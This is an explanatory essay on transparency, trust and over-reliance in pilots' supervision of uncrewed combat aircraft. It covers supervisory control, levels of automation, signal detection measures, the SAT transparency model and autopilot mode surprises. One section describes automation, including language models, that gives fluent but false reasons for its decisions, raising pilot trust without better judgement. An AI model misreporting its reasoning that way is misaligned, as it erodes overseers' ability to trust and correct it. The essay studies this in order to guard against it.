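# Transparency, Trust and Over-Reliance in the Human Supervision of Autonomous Aircraft

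## Supervising an aircraft that flies itself

Supervising an autonomous aircraft is a form of supervisory control, in which a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes while a computer handles the moment-to-moment control. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have written about supervisory control since at least the 1960s, covering undersea vehicles, power stations and factories as well as aircraft. In all of these, the operator must decide case by case whether to let the automation continue or to override it, often without having followed everything it was doing.

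In early October 2026, a US Air Force pilot flying an F-22 Raptor, a single-seat fighter, directed an uncrewed jet called the YFQ-44A while both were in the air. Anduril builds the YFQ-44A for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, under which the Air Force wants 500 combat-ready, semi-autonomous aircraft by 2032 and 1,000 in all. In *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, Stassis (2026) reports that the pilot acted as an airborne "quarterback", giving high-level directives that the onboard software interpreted and executed in real time as manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. ExecutiveGov describes the instructions as broad and tactical, so the software had to work out how to carry them out.

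This was the first time a fighter had controlled a YFQ-44A in flight, but an F-22 had already directed another uncrewed jet. FlightGlobal's *F-22 successfully controls uncrewed MQ-20 in demonstration flight* describes an October 2025 test in which an F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct an MQ-20 Avenger, which often serves as a stand-in for the newer aircraft. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) notes that crewed fighters flew beside the YFQ-44A in the summer of 2026 but did not control it. *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres, the simulated tasks or the autonomy software. The YFQ-44A test is therefore good evidence that a fighter pilot can direct such an aircraft, but very little evidence of how well a pilot can supervise one.

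### Supervisory control

The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with managing people. A supervisor gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and then summarise the results for the supervisor. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) replaces the staff with a computer. In the paper's strict sense of the term, the computer closes a control loop on its own, sensing the state of the aircraft and its surroundings, acting, and sensing again, with only blanket authorisation from the supervisor. In a looser sense, the computer only translates commands into detailed actions, or condenses raw data for display, and gets no immediate feedback. The supervisor may be unable to tell which is happening, because he or she sees and acts only through the computer.

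In the simplest example, a lift operator sees a passenger coming and presses the button to reopen the closing doors. Unlike a pilot directing a second jet, the operator can see everything that matters.

Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divided the supervisor's work into a cycle of five steps:

1. Planning: deciding what the computer should do, and when it should stop.
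2. Instructing: giving the computer the plan in a form it can execute.
3. Monitoring: watching the automation work and making small adjustments.
4. Intervening: breaking into the automatic control to stop a task, start another or deal with an emergency.
5. Learning: drawing on experience to plan better.

The F-22 pilot might plan by deciding that the uncrewed jet will search one sector, and instruct it by sending that order. The pilot then monitors the jet by glancing at a display between other duties, and could intervene by calling it back when it heads for airspace that another aircraft occupies. If the software makes the jet turn too wide, the pilot learns to allow for that next time.

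The steps of supervision repeat at different rates. Supervisors monitor and adjust almost constantly. They intervene and then give new instructions less often, and they apply what they have learned to planning least often. Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010) observe in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the US Army, that the need to monitor and intervene depends on the quality of the planning and instruction.

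The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes the resulting jobs as ones with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". A fighter pilot has plenty else to do, but this makes supervision harder because the uncrewed aircraft gets only part of the pilot's attention. Because even a full-time supervisor could not keep up with everything, Sheridan and Hennessy conclude that the system should provide only the information a decision requires, present it in the most understandable form, alert the supervisor to conditions that may need attention, and either suggest courses of action or show the likely results of the alternatives. These recommendations already include much of what researchers now call transparency.

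### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and officials commonly describe a person's role in relation to a loop, meaning the cycle of decision and action. A person is in the loop if the automation needs their approval to act, on the loop if it acts unless they stop it, and out of the loop if they have no part in the decision once the system is running.

New Atlas' *Skunk Works makes history* describes the pilot in the 2025 F-22 demonstration as on the loop, meaning that the pilot supervised and could intervene. Taylor's *YFQ-44A collaborative combat aircraft begins flight testing* (2025) reports that Anduril used the same phrase for the operator in that aircraft's first flights. The October 2026 flight also looks like on-the-loop control because the software executed the directives in real time, but the pilot may still have had to approve some of the simulated combat tasks.

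The US Department of Defense uses these terms more narrowly, to describe the human role in selecting and engaging targets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). With a human in the loop, a weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. With a human on the loop, the operator can monitor and halt an engagement. With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets without further intervention. A guided missile that steers itself to a target the operator chose therefore counts as "in the loop", even though nobody controls its flight. By the same reasoning, an operator could be on the loop for an aircraft's flight but in the loop for its weapons.

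This looseness is one reason to be wary of the vocabulary. DiNapoli (2026) argues in *The End of the Loop* that the concept helped people discuss simpler, linear systems but is no longer useful now that systems are more complex. The terms still help when applied to a particular function, such as navigation or weapon release, rather than to a whole aircraft. But they only describe who has the authority to stop the machine. An operator counts as on the loop whether they have a clear display and a minute to think or a blank display and two seconds.

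### Levels and stages of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) introduced a finer scale of ten levels in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles. The version below follows Chen and colleagues' 2010 review.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 10 | Makes all decisions, acts, and ignores the person |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it "decides" to |
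| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person as necessary |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto an action, then acts |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 4 | Suggests one course of action |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and does everything |

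The line between in the loop and on the loop falls between levels 5 and 6. The difference in design is small, but when a busy or distracted operator doesn't respond, the automation waits at level 5 and goes ahead at level 6. From level 7 upwards, the operator learns of an action only afterwards, if at all, and can at best cut it short.

The scale covers only the choice and execution of an action. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. An uncrewed jet might find radar contacts and rank them by threat without human help, propose one to the pilot, and wait for approval before acting on it. Either "highly automated" or "under human control" would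 be an accurate but uninformative description of this aircraft. The pilot would also be approving a proposal based on a search and a ranking they had not checked.

Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes human activity rather than simply replacing it. At level 10, for example, the person can only watch. Chen and colleagues warn that this turns supervision into a vigilance task and can lead to complacency, in which the operator monitors the automation less than its error rate warrants. They recommend a level of automation that keeps the workload challenging but manageable and the operator aware enough of the situation to do the job.

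### Situation awareness

The engineer Mica Endsley defined situation awareness in 1995 as a state of knowledge about a dynamic environment. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) summarises her three levels. A person first perceives the basic elements of the situation, then comprehends what they mean together, and then uses that understanding to project what will happen in the near future.

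Suppose an uncrewed jet turns north. In Endsley's three-level account, a pilot who notices the turn has perception. A pilot who also realises that the jet is turning towards a new radar contact has comprehension, and one who foresees that it will cross another aircraft's path in forty seconds has projection. Only the pilot with projection can step in before there is a problem. Each level builds on the one below, so a pilot who missed the turn is unlikely to foresee the conflict. Chen and colleagues later based the three levels of transparency in their SAT model on Endsley's levels, but theirs describe what an interface shows rather than what a person knows.

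### Four possible outcomes

Good situation awareness helps a supervisor with a recurring decision, whether to accept or reject what the automation proposes or is doing. For an operator on the loop, leaving the automation alone counts as accepting. Because the automation may be right or wrong in either case, there are four possible outcomes. Chen and colleagues match these to terms from research on automation use and from signal detection theory, a method for measuring how well an observer tells a signal from noise.

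| Automation | Operator | Kind of use | Signal detection term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts | Proper use | Hit |
| Right | Rejects | Disuse, or under-reliance | Miss |
| Wrong | Accepts | Misuse, or over-reliance | False alarm |
| Wrong | Rejects | Proper disuse | Correct rejection |

The "signal" in this scheme is correct advice, so a "false alarm" is a wrong suggestion that the operator accepted. This differs from the everyday meaning of a warning when nothing is wrong.

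Chen and colleagues add a fifth case to the four cells, in which the operator rightly rejects a plan but replaces it with another bad one. Spotting an error and knowing how to fix it are separate skills, so an operator who scores well on the first may still do poorly on the second.

Two rates summarise an operator's record. The hit rate is the share of correct advice the operator accepts. The correct rejection rate is the share of wrong advice the operator rejects, and the false alarm rate is 1 minus the correct rejection rate. Disuse lowers the hit rate, and misuse lowers the correct rejection rate.

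Neither rate means much alone, since an operator can get a perfect hit rate by agreeing with everything. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell right advice from wrong, called sensitivity, from a general leaning towards yes or no, called response bias:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on the standard bell curve that has that proportion of the curve's area to its left. The point is measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the area lies to the left of the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. About 84% lies to the left of the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1. About 16% lies to the left of the point one standard deviation below the middle, so z(0.16) is about −1.

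Sensitivity, d′, is 0 when the operator accepts wrong advice as often as right advice, and it grows as the difference between the two rates increases. Bias, c, is 0 when the operator favours neither accepting nor rejecting advice, negative when the operator favours accepting, and positive when the operator favours rejecting.

If an aid is 80% reliable, 80 of every 100 recommendations are right. An operator who accepts all 100 makes 80 correct decisions, but catches none of the 20 errors and adds nothing to the automation. The table compares this operator with two hypothetical operators who examine the advice.

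| Operator | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 0 | 80 | 0 | Strongly negative |
| Leans towards accepting | 72 | 12 | 84 | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| Leans towards rejecting | 56 | 17 | 73 | 1.56 | +0.26 |

(In the first row both rates equal 1, where z has no finite value, so analysts move such rates slightly inwards before calculating. With 0.99 for both, d′ is 0 and c is −2.33.)

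The operator who leans towards rejecting advice has the lowest score for correct decisions, seven points below the operator who never looks at the advice, but catches 17 of the 20 errors. The two operators who examine the advice are almost equally good at distinguishing correct advice from incorrect advice, but they differ in how much evidence they want before agreeing.

Which of these operators is preferable in the cockpit depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose that rejecting wrong advice always leads to a sound alternative, and that accepting wrong advice is k times as harmful as rejecting right advice. The operator who leans towards rejecting then does better than the one who accepts everything if k exceeds about 1.4, and better than the one who leans towards accepting if k exceeds 3.2. k is far higher than that if the wrong advice would send an aircraft into another's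 path, and higher still if a needless rejection only lengthens the route slightly.

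## What transparency means

An operator's ability to tell right advice from wrong depends partly on skill and partly on the information available. A pilot who knows only that an uncrewed jet is about to turn left has almost no basis for judging the turn. Transparency is the quality of an interface that lets the operator understand the automation's intent, its reasoning, the outcomes it predicts and how uncertain those outcomes are. Researchers broadly agree on this idea but disagree about what transparency is a property of and how much it covers.

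### Competing definitions

In 2014, Chen and colleagues defined transparency as a "descriptive quality of an interface", meaning its capacity to help an operator comprehend an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning process. An agent here is a robot or piece of software that pursues goals with some independence. On this definition, transparency is a property of the display, so two pilots with identical screens have equally transparent interfaces even if one is too tired to understand what the screen shows.

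*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, instead describes transparency as the operator's awareness of the agent's behaviour, reliability and intention. The tired pilot would have less transparency under this definition. A practical reason to prefer the 2014 definition is that it lets researchers test whether a more transparent display makes operators more aware, which would be true by definition if transparency were awareness.

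In 2003, Mica Endsley and two co-authors gave a third definition, "the understandability and predictability of the system". This makes transparency a property of the whole system. A simple autopilot that holds altitude could be transparent with hardly any display, since a pilot who learned its rules in training knows what it will do.

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) adopts Endsley's phrase but says training is unlikely to be enough for systems that learn, because their behaviour changes and the operator's mental model, or picture of how the system works, goes out of date. It therefore divides transparency into display transparency, which gives a real-time understanding of the system's actions, and explainability, which explains the logic behind its past actions. In fast-moving operations, the committee expects operators to base decisions mainly on the display and to use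 explanations to improve their mental model for next time.

In the Delft doctoral thesis *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, Verhagen (2026) distinguishes transparency from explainability by function rather than timing: transparency discloses information, and explainability clarifies it. A reason that appears beside a proposal is hard to classify by either function or timing, because it clarifies the proposal and arrives in real time. Chen and colleagues count it as part of transparency, which suits a supervisor who has to decide before the aircraft acts.

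The word also has a political sense. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on military AI, observes that for some governments transparency means states disclose how they test and evaluate their systems, while for others it means commanders understand the systems and can intervene. A country could publish every test result and still not show its pilots what an autonomous aircraft is doing.

### What the machine conveys about itself and the person

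Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, offers the broadest account. Joseph Lyons, a US Air Force researcher, thought that earlier work had confined the concept too narrowly to explanations of a robot's behaviour. He describes six "models", or bodies of information, that a robot and its wider system should convey to the user. Four concern the robot and its surroundings:

- The intentional model covers why the designers built the robot and the general principles on which it acts, including whether it might override a person's order.
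- The task model covers its current goal, its progress, its capabilities and its errors.
- The analytical model covers how it reaches decisions.
- The environment model covers its picture of the terrain, weather, threats and time limits.

Lyons illustrates the task model with a search-and-rescue robot that hovers over one spot for a long time. The hovering makes sense if the operator knows that the robot is checking a victim for signs of life, but it suggests a fault if the robot is supposed to be returning to base. For the analytical model, he imagines a robot that combines satellite imagery with data from ground sensors. An operator who knows that an enemy has compromised the ground sensors can take more manual control.

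The remaining two models concern the person. The teamwork model covers who is responsible for each task and the level of automation in force. The human state model covers the robot's estimate of the person's workload, emotions and fatigue. Lyons envisages robots that recommend more autonomy for themselves when the person is overloaded, or even take control when the person's fatigue makes the situation unsafe. A pilot who didn't know that a jet had such a feature could wrongly believe it was still waiting for approval.

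Lyons also treats training, like the interface, as a way to provide transparency, especially for the intentional and analytical models. He warns that studies in which novices use a robot briefly may be misleading, because people who understand the robot deeply could rely on it to a different degree.

### The three levels of the SAT model

Chen and colleagues developed their definition into the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. At level 1, the interface shows the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. Level 2 adds the reasoning behind those actions, including the constraints and opportunities the agent considers. Level 3 adds the agent's projection of what will happen, including the likely consequences, the chance of success and the projection's uncertainty.

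The levels correspond to Endsley's perception, comprehension and projection, but they cover only the agent, not everything relevant in the environment. A pilot could fully understand why an uncrewed jet is turning and still miss a third aircraft approaching from behind.

The model also draws on John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 work on trust in automation, which identified purpose, process and performance as the bases of trust. Chen and colleagues apply these to an uncrewed vehicle. Understanding its purpose means knowing that it is looking for threats along a route. Understanding its process means knowing whether the algorithm identifies threats or only monitors an area, and understanding its performance means knowing, for example, that it is unreliable over certain terrain. Lee later proposed that interfaces show all three, and their history, in a simplified form.

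Purpose, process and performance do not correspond one-to-one with the three SAT levels. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) lists all three under level 1, mentions purpose again under level 2, and puts the history of performance under level 3. This is partly because the model also draws on a framework for designing software agents in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. The paper places desires and intentions at level 1 and beliefs at level 2, so what the agent takes to be true about the world appears among its reasons.

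Endsley's levels are cumulative, but Chen and colleagues point out that the SAT levels need not be. An operator short of time may need only levels 1 and 3, the proposed action and its projected outcome, to make a sufficiently informed decision. This is plausible when the operator knows nothing relevant that the software lacks. But an operator who skips level 2 cannot notice that the projection depends on a mistaken assumption, and catching such mistakes is a large part of the operator's job. Chen and colleagues also stress that they do not expect transparency always to raise trust, because a display that shows an agent to be unreliable should lower it.

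### A reroute around weather

Suppose a fighter pilot is supervising an uncrewed jet on its way to search an area 120 nautical miles ahead. At 14:10 the jet is flying straight there at six nautical miles a minute and should arrive at 14:30. Its planning software then proposes a detour around a thunderstorm and waits for the pilot's approval. A display that follows the SAT model might show the following, using figures invented for this example.

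| Level | Display | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goal and action | Goal: reach search area. Now: on direct route, storm 60 miles ahead. Proposal: turn at 14:12 and pass west of storm. | Radar picture is 6 minutes old; storm may have moved 2 to 3 miles. |
| 2. Reasoning | Storm will block direct route by 14:20. Limits: stay 20 miles from thunderstorms; arrive with at least 1,200 kg of fuel. East is shorter, but storm is moving east. | Probably a thunderstorm, possibly only heavy rain. |
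| 3. Outcome | West: arrive 14:35 with 1,400 kg of fuel. Direct: arrive 14:30 with 1,500 kg. | West: arrive 14:33 to 14:38 with 1,340 to 1,440 kg; clear of storm in 9 of 10 forecasts. Direct: clear in 2 of 10. |

A pilot who has just heard from another aircraft that the storm has collapsed can see from level 2 that the detour no longer has a purpose. If the search must begin by 14:32, level 3 reveals the problem. A pilot with no extra information and thirty seconds to spare could reasonably read levels 1 and 3 and approve the detour.

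The original SAT model puts uncertainty at level 3, but the example needs it at every level. The National Academies cite a scheme from Endsley and Debra Jones that explains why. Data can be old, missing or contradictory. The system can misclassify what the data show. Its forecast can be wrong even when it has assessed the present correctly, and the chosen action can fail to produce the desired result.

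How to present uncertainty is less settled. Chen and colleagues call the literature "anything but clear", but suggest using ranges instead of numerical probabilities, and graphics where possible. They note that a rise from 95% to 99% looks slight, but it raises the odds from 19 to 1 to 99 to 1. Counts such as "9 of 10 forecasts" helped people reason in some studies and made no difference in others.

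They also recommend that military displays describe outcomes as chances of success, because people who see a choice in terms of losses tend to gamble to avoid a certain loss. In the example, the detour is a certain loss of five minutes and the direct route is a gamble on the storm, so a display that emphasised the lost time might lead the pilot to choose the direct route.

Most of the information in the table can be shown without text. Chen and colleagues describe one prototype that draws a proposed path as a dashed line on a map and makes it solid once the operator confirms the plan. In another design, blocks represent fuel and turn red if a plan would use more than the reserve allows. Short messages can also be misread. Chen, Lakhmani, Stowers and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, describe a convoy-planning aid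 that gave "Dense Fog ahead" as its reason for a new route. In another version, the message ended with "1 hour". This was the age of the report, but a reader could easily take it for the distance to the fog or the length of the delay.

### Information in both directions

The 2018 article revises the SAT model so that information also flows from the person to the agent. The operator can correct the agent at each level by changing its goal, questioning its reasoning or supplying information that alters its projections. The agent also shows how it understands the person's task and the tasks they share. In an example from Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, a planning agent works with three constraints. The operator knows from intelligence reports that one of them is unimportant and tells the agent to ignore it. If the agent did not display its reasoning, the operator might never learn that this constraint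 was distorting the plan.

In the reroute example, the pilot could enter a new requirement that the jet arrive by 14:32. The software might then propose the eastern route, which would get the jet there at 14:31 but avoid the storm in only 6 of 10 forecasts. The pilot could choose between punctuality and safety, whereas the original display only offered a detour to accept or reject.

The revised model also links the levels within the agent's decision-making. The article illustrates this with a vehicle that has to visit a tree and then a sign. The vehicle meets an obstruction on the way to the tree, so it plans a different path to the sign. It then gets stuck in a puddle, and getting out becomes its new goal. Each change of goal alters the relevant constraints and the projected outcome, and each failed projection leads to a new plan.

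The levels are only partly independent. A designer can display one without another, but a change in one usually changes the rest. If the pilot enters a new deadline and the display updates the route but not the fuel estimate, showing the old estimate is worse than showing none.

Two-way transparency requires more capable software than the 2014 definition did. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues say their revision mainly suits agents that can learn from human input or at least understand it. In *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming*, Holder, Huang and colleagues define two-way transparency as the ability of both people and AI agents to obtain the information they need about the team and its work, understand it and predict what follows. They add that far fewer studies have examined the flow of information from person to machine, so this half of the revised model is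 still mostly a proposal.

### Related ideas

*System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, a review of research on human-robot interaction, reports that researchers often equate transparency with the observability and predictability of a system's behaviour. Chen and colleagues cite work that also includes directability, the operator's ability to guide the system. The US Defense Science Board likewise grouped low observability, predictability and directability together in its list of barriers to trust in autonomous systems.

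Observability, predictability and directability are worth distinguishing because each can occur without the others. The jet in the example is observable if the pilot can see it leave its route. It is predictable if the pilot could have foreseen the turn, even if only because the jet always passes west of storms for reasons nobody knows. It is directable if the pilot can send it another way. A jet with a complete SAT display and a broken command link would be transparent but not directable.

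An explanation given after the flight comes too late for the decision it explains, but it can teach the pilot how the software treats storms and so improve the next decision. The National Academies note that long explanations are hard to absorb under a high workload. They also note that AI systems have tended to recount the whole path to a conclusion, in what one group of researchers called soliloquies.

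A bare confidence figure arrives in time but leaves out too much. Suppose that the display showed only "Reroute west: 81%". The reroute is a good idea if the radar data are sound, the software has classified the storm correctly, the storm will block the route and the detour will work. If these are independent and each is 95% likely, the chance that all four hold is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

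But the figure would be the same if three were certain and the fourth, the radar data, were only 81% likely to be sound. A fresh radar sweep could then remove the doubt in seconds, but the pilot could not tell this from the number. Whether such figures help people to trust automation appropriately is a separate, empirical question.

### When the displayed reason is not the real one

Suppose a neural network trained on recorded flights chose the western route. Most of those flights went west because of an airspace restriction that no longer exists, and the network learned to go west, but the display gives the thunderstorm as the reason. The storm is real and avoiding it is sensible, but the storm had no effect on the choice.

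This display fails every definition that includes the agent's reasoning, because a pilot who believes in reasoning that never took place hasn't understood the agent. It also fails Endsley's test of predictability, though perhaps not at once, since the pilot's expectations will hold until the jet makes the same detour in a clear sky. Yet the display would pass ordinary checks. An inspector with a list of the SAT levels would find a goal, a reason and a projection. Pilots would report that they understood the jet, and they would be marked correct on a comprehension test that used the displayed reason as the right answer.

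A stated reason can mislead even a conscientious pilot, who might find the storm on the radar and approve the route although the storm played no part in the software's choice. When right and wrong advice come with equally plausible reasons, the operator becomes more likely to accept both, which changes response bias without improving sensitivity. The National Academies cite studies in which explanations raised trust, at the risk of over-reliance, even when they contained no meaningful new information.

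How likely this is depends on the software. A conventional route planner calculates a cost for each route from distance, fuel and weather, and the display can take its reasons from the same calculation. Early rule-based systems such as MYCIN, a medical program, could show the chain of rules that led to a conclusion. Those explanations were accurate, but critics found them unsatisfactory because a trace of the rules often doesn't tell people what they need to know.

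A learned controller has no such list of rules. Endsley (2023) observes in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* that even the developers often do not know which features of a situation a learned system uses. Engineers can estimate how much each input influenced an output, but these estimates, which Verhagen calls feature attributions, can be wrong.

Language models make the problem harder to notice. If engineers attach one to a learned flight controller to describe its actions in plain English, the description comes from a separate system and can be fluent even when it does not match what the controller did. A single model that both chooses a route and explains the choice has a similar weakness, because it can write a convincing reason without an accurate record of the computation behind the choice. Endsley argues that the more naturally an AI system communicates, the less able people are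 to judge its trustworthiness.

Engineers can test for the mismatch, at least in simulation, but a pilot with two minutes to decide cannot. Engineers can remove the storm from the input, leave everything else unchanged and run the software again. If it still proposes the western route, the storm was not necessary to the decision, though it may have played a part. If closed airspace also blocked the direct route, for example, either obstacle alone would have been enough, and removing one would change nothing. Engineers would therefore have to remove inputs in combination, and ten inputs that can each be present or absent give 1,024 cases. Artificial cases may also differ so much from the training data that engineers can learn little from them about normal flight. If the system keeps learning, its behaviour can also change enough that earlier test results no longer apply.

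Pilots need to know the real cause of the software's decisions because a pilot who is wrong about why the jet turned west today has no good basis for predicting what it will do tomorrow, or for knowing when to watch it more closely. They can judge a single decision without knowing its cause, provided they can verify everything that matters. For example, if a storm blocks the direct route and the western route is safe, turning west is right however the software arrived at it.

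Designers could word the display to reflect this difference. The message "This route avoids the storm" describes the route, and the pilot can check it against the radar. "Turning west because of the storm" explains why the software is turning, so designers should use that wording only if the engineers have evidence that the explanation is true.

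## The argument that a human supervisor needs transparency

A pilot who supervises an uncrewed jet should stop it when it is about to do something wrong and otherwise leave it alone. Since the early 1980s, human-factors researchers have argued that people cannot do this reliably if all they get from the machine is its behaviour. Assembled from several of their papers, the argument for transparency runs as follows:

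1. The automation sometimes errs, and the person is there to catch the errors.
2. Catching errors without blocking good actions requires the person to tell them apart case by case.
3. The automation's behaviour or advice alone does not allow this.
4. Information about its intent, reasoning and projected outcomes does.
5. The person has the time and the inclination to use that information.

Therefore, the supervisor needs transparency for as long as a person is responsible for intervening.

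The conclusion is conditional, so someone who thinks no person should supervise the aircraft could accept it. Accidents, pilots' reports and analysis of the supervisor's task support premises 1 to 3. Premises 4 and 5 are empirical claims about what people do with a display, which researchers have to test by experiment.

### A person to catch the errors

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, explains how operators came to supervise automation. The paper deals mainly with industrial process plants but takes some examples from flight decks. Bainbridge observes that designers who see the operator as unreliable automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These include monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

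Taking over is harder for someone who has only been watching, because manual skills fade without use and the operator lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled a plant by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

The *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, defines an autonomous system as one that can put together and choose between courses of action using its own understanding of the world. An uncrewed jet with such a system can work exactly as its designers intended and still choose badly if that understanding is wrong.

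One objection is that very reliable automation may make the supervisor pointless. Much of the evidence for this comes from Bainbridge herself, who cites vigilance experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist then at the University of California, San Diego, later wrote that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because its supervisors learn complacency. If the software errs once in a thousand decisions, the supervisor will probably miss that error, and may block several good decisions while waiting for it.

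Whether the person is still worth having depends on what the errors cost. Take the hypothetical operator from the first section who leans towards accepting advice, and who accepts 90% of right advice and rejects 60% of wrong advice. Let p be the share of advice that is wrong, and suppose again that accepting wrong advice is k times as harmful as rejecting right advice. Having this operator is better than having nobody if

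p × 0.6 × k > (1 − p) × 0.1

k has to exceed only about 0.67 when 20% of the advice is wrong, but about 167 when 0.1% is wrong. A mid-air collision is far more than 167 times as bad as a slightly longer route, so a supervisor could still be worthwhile for preventing collisions, but not for preventing small inefficiencies. The figure of 167 is optimistic because it assumes that the operator still catches 60% of errors when errors are rare. If reduced vigilance meant the operator caught only 6%, k would have to exceed 1,665.

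When a system is highly reliable, the argument therefore applies only to errors with serious consequences, but for those errors the operator's ability to tell right advice from wrong becomes more valuable. If the same operator accepted 99% of right advice instead of 90%, and still caught 60% of errors, the threshold at a 0.1% error rate would fall from 167 to about 17. Bainbridge suggests that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

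### Telling bad actions from good ones

The second premise is almost a matter of logic. To do better than someone who always accepts or always rejects, the operator has to reject wrong actions more often than right ones.

Pilots can do part of this in advance, by not using the automation where it performs badly. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* expects airmen to choose when and where to use autonomy according to their trust in it, the risk and their ability to verify what it does. That choice reduces the number of errors, but some will still occur in conditions where the pilot uses the automation. A good track record has the same limitation, since it shows how often the software errs but not whether the current turn is an error.

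The third premise needs more support. Bainbridge argues that a computer can apply fully specified rules faster than a person, to more variables and with more precise criteria, so nobody can check in real time that it is applying them correctly. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task", since the operator has no obvious standard for what is acceptable if the designers chose a computer because human judgement was not good enough.

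Automation can also hide a problem by compensating for it. In 1985, the outer right engine of a China Airlines Boeing 747 slowly lost power. This would have made the aircraft yaw to the right, but the autopilot corrected for it, so the aircraft flew almost normally until the autopilot reached its limit. The crew then had too little time to find the cause, and the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it, severely damaged.

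Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, uses this case to argue that the fault lies in poor feedback, not in automation itself. He compares a captain who hands control to the autopilot with one who hands it to the first officer. Neither captain is flying, but a first officer who had to hold more and more correction against a failing engine would probably have remarked on it, and the captain would have started looking for the cause.

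A 1987 crew report gives some support to this comparison. At 35,000 feet, the second officer was feeding all three engines from the number 2 fuel tank when he noticed that the level in the number 3 tank was falling. He did not know why, but he mentioned it. The captain sent him to look at the wing, and then saw that the control wheel was turned to the right. When the first officer disengaged the autopilot, the aircraft began to roll. The aircraft was losing a large amount of fuel, and the autopilot had been quietly correcting an imbalance that had reached about 2,000 pounds.

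Norman's third case involves no automation. In 1979, a commuter aircraft crashed while landing on Cape Cod, killing the captain. The first officer had said that the approach was too low, and the captain had not answered. The captain was incapacitated, and possibly already dead from a heart attack, but he was also the president of the airline and hardly ever answered such calls. The first officer therefore had almost no way to tell from his silence whether he was ignoring the call or unable to respond.

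But the same case shows that the third premise is too strong if it means that behaviour is never enough. The accident investigators thought that the steep descent and high speed should have worried the first officer whatever the reason for the silence. Similarly, a supervisor who sees an uncrewed jet heading for a hillside does not need an explanation of its reasoning. The premise is more defensible if it means that supervisors often cannot tell good actions from bad ones by behaviour alone, or cannot do so in time.

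Norman chose these cases to illustrate his argument, so they are not evidence of how often autopilots compensate silently without harm. He also acknowledges that the information was technically there, because the autopilot moved the control wheel in plain view of the crew. But nothing drew the crews' attention to it.

### Pilots surprised by their own autopilots

Research on airliners by Nadine Sarter and David Woods provides better evidence on timing. An airliner's autopilot has many modes, each with a different rule for controlling the aircraft, and it can switch between them without a command from the pilot. Their paper *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993) describes several examples on the Boeing 737-300. If a pilot selects too steep a rate of climb, the system switches to a mode that keeps the airspeed safe. Early in a take-off with the automatic throttle on, a pilot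 who wants to stop must disconnect it, or it will push the throttles forward again after the pilot has pulled them back.

Each of these rules has a sensible purpose, but a pilot who has forgotten one will see the aircraft do something inexplicable. In *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation*, Sarter and Woods report that such mode changes surprised pilots, both when the aircraft reached a target and when the system stepped in to protect the aircraft. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, collect the questions pilots asked when they described such incidents: what the system was doing, why it had done it and what it would do next. The pilots did not know of the SAT model, but their questions correspond closely to its three levels.

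According to Woods and Sarter, crews generally discovered their misunderstanding when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, rather than from the displays. By then they sometimes had too little time to recover. The displays did show the active mode, but as a short label, and one pilot said it could change unnoticed unless you stared at it. Woods and Sarter therefore distinguish the availability of data from its observability, which concerns how much mental work it takes to understand the data.

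They found that surprises were most likely when the automation acted without an immediately preceding instruction, the crew did not fully understand how it worked, and it gave weak feedback about what it was doing and would do next. An uncrewed jet that carries out broad directives is designed to act without immediate instructions. If the other two conditions also hold, its supervisor is in a worse position than an airline pilot, who can at least feel the aircraft move.

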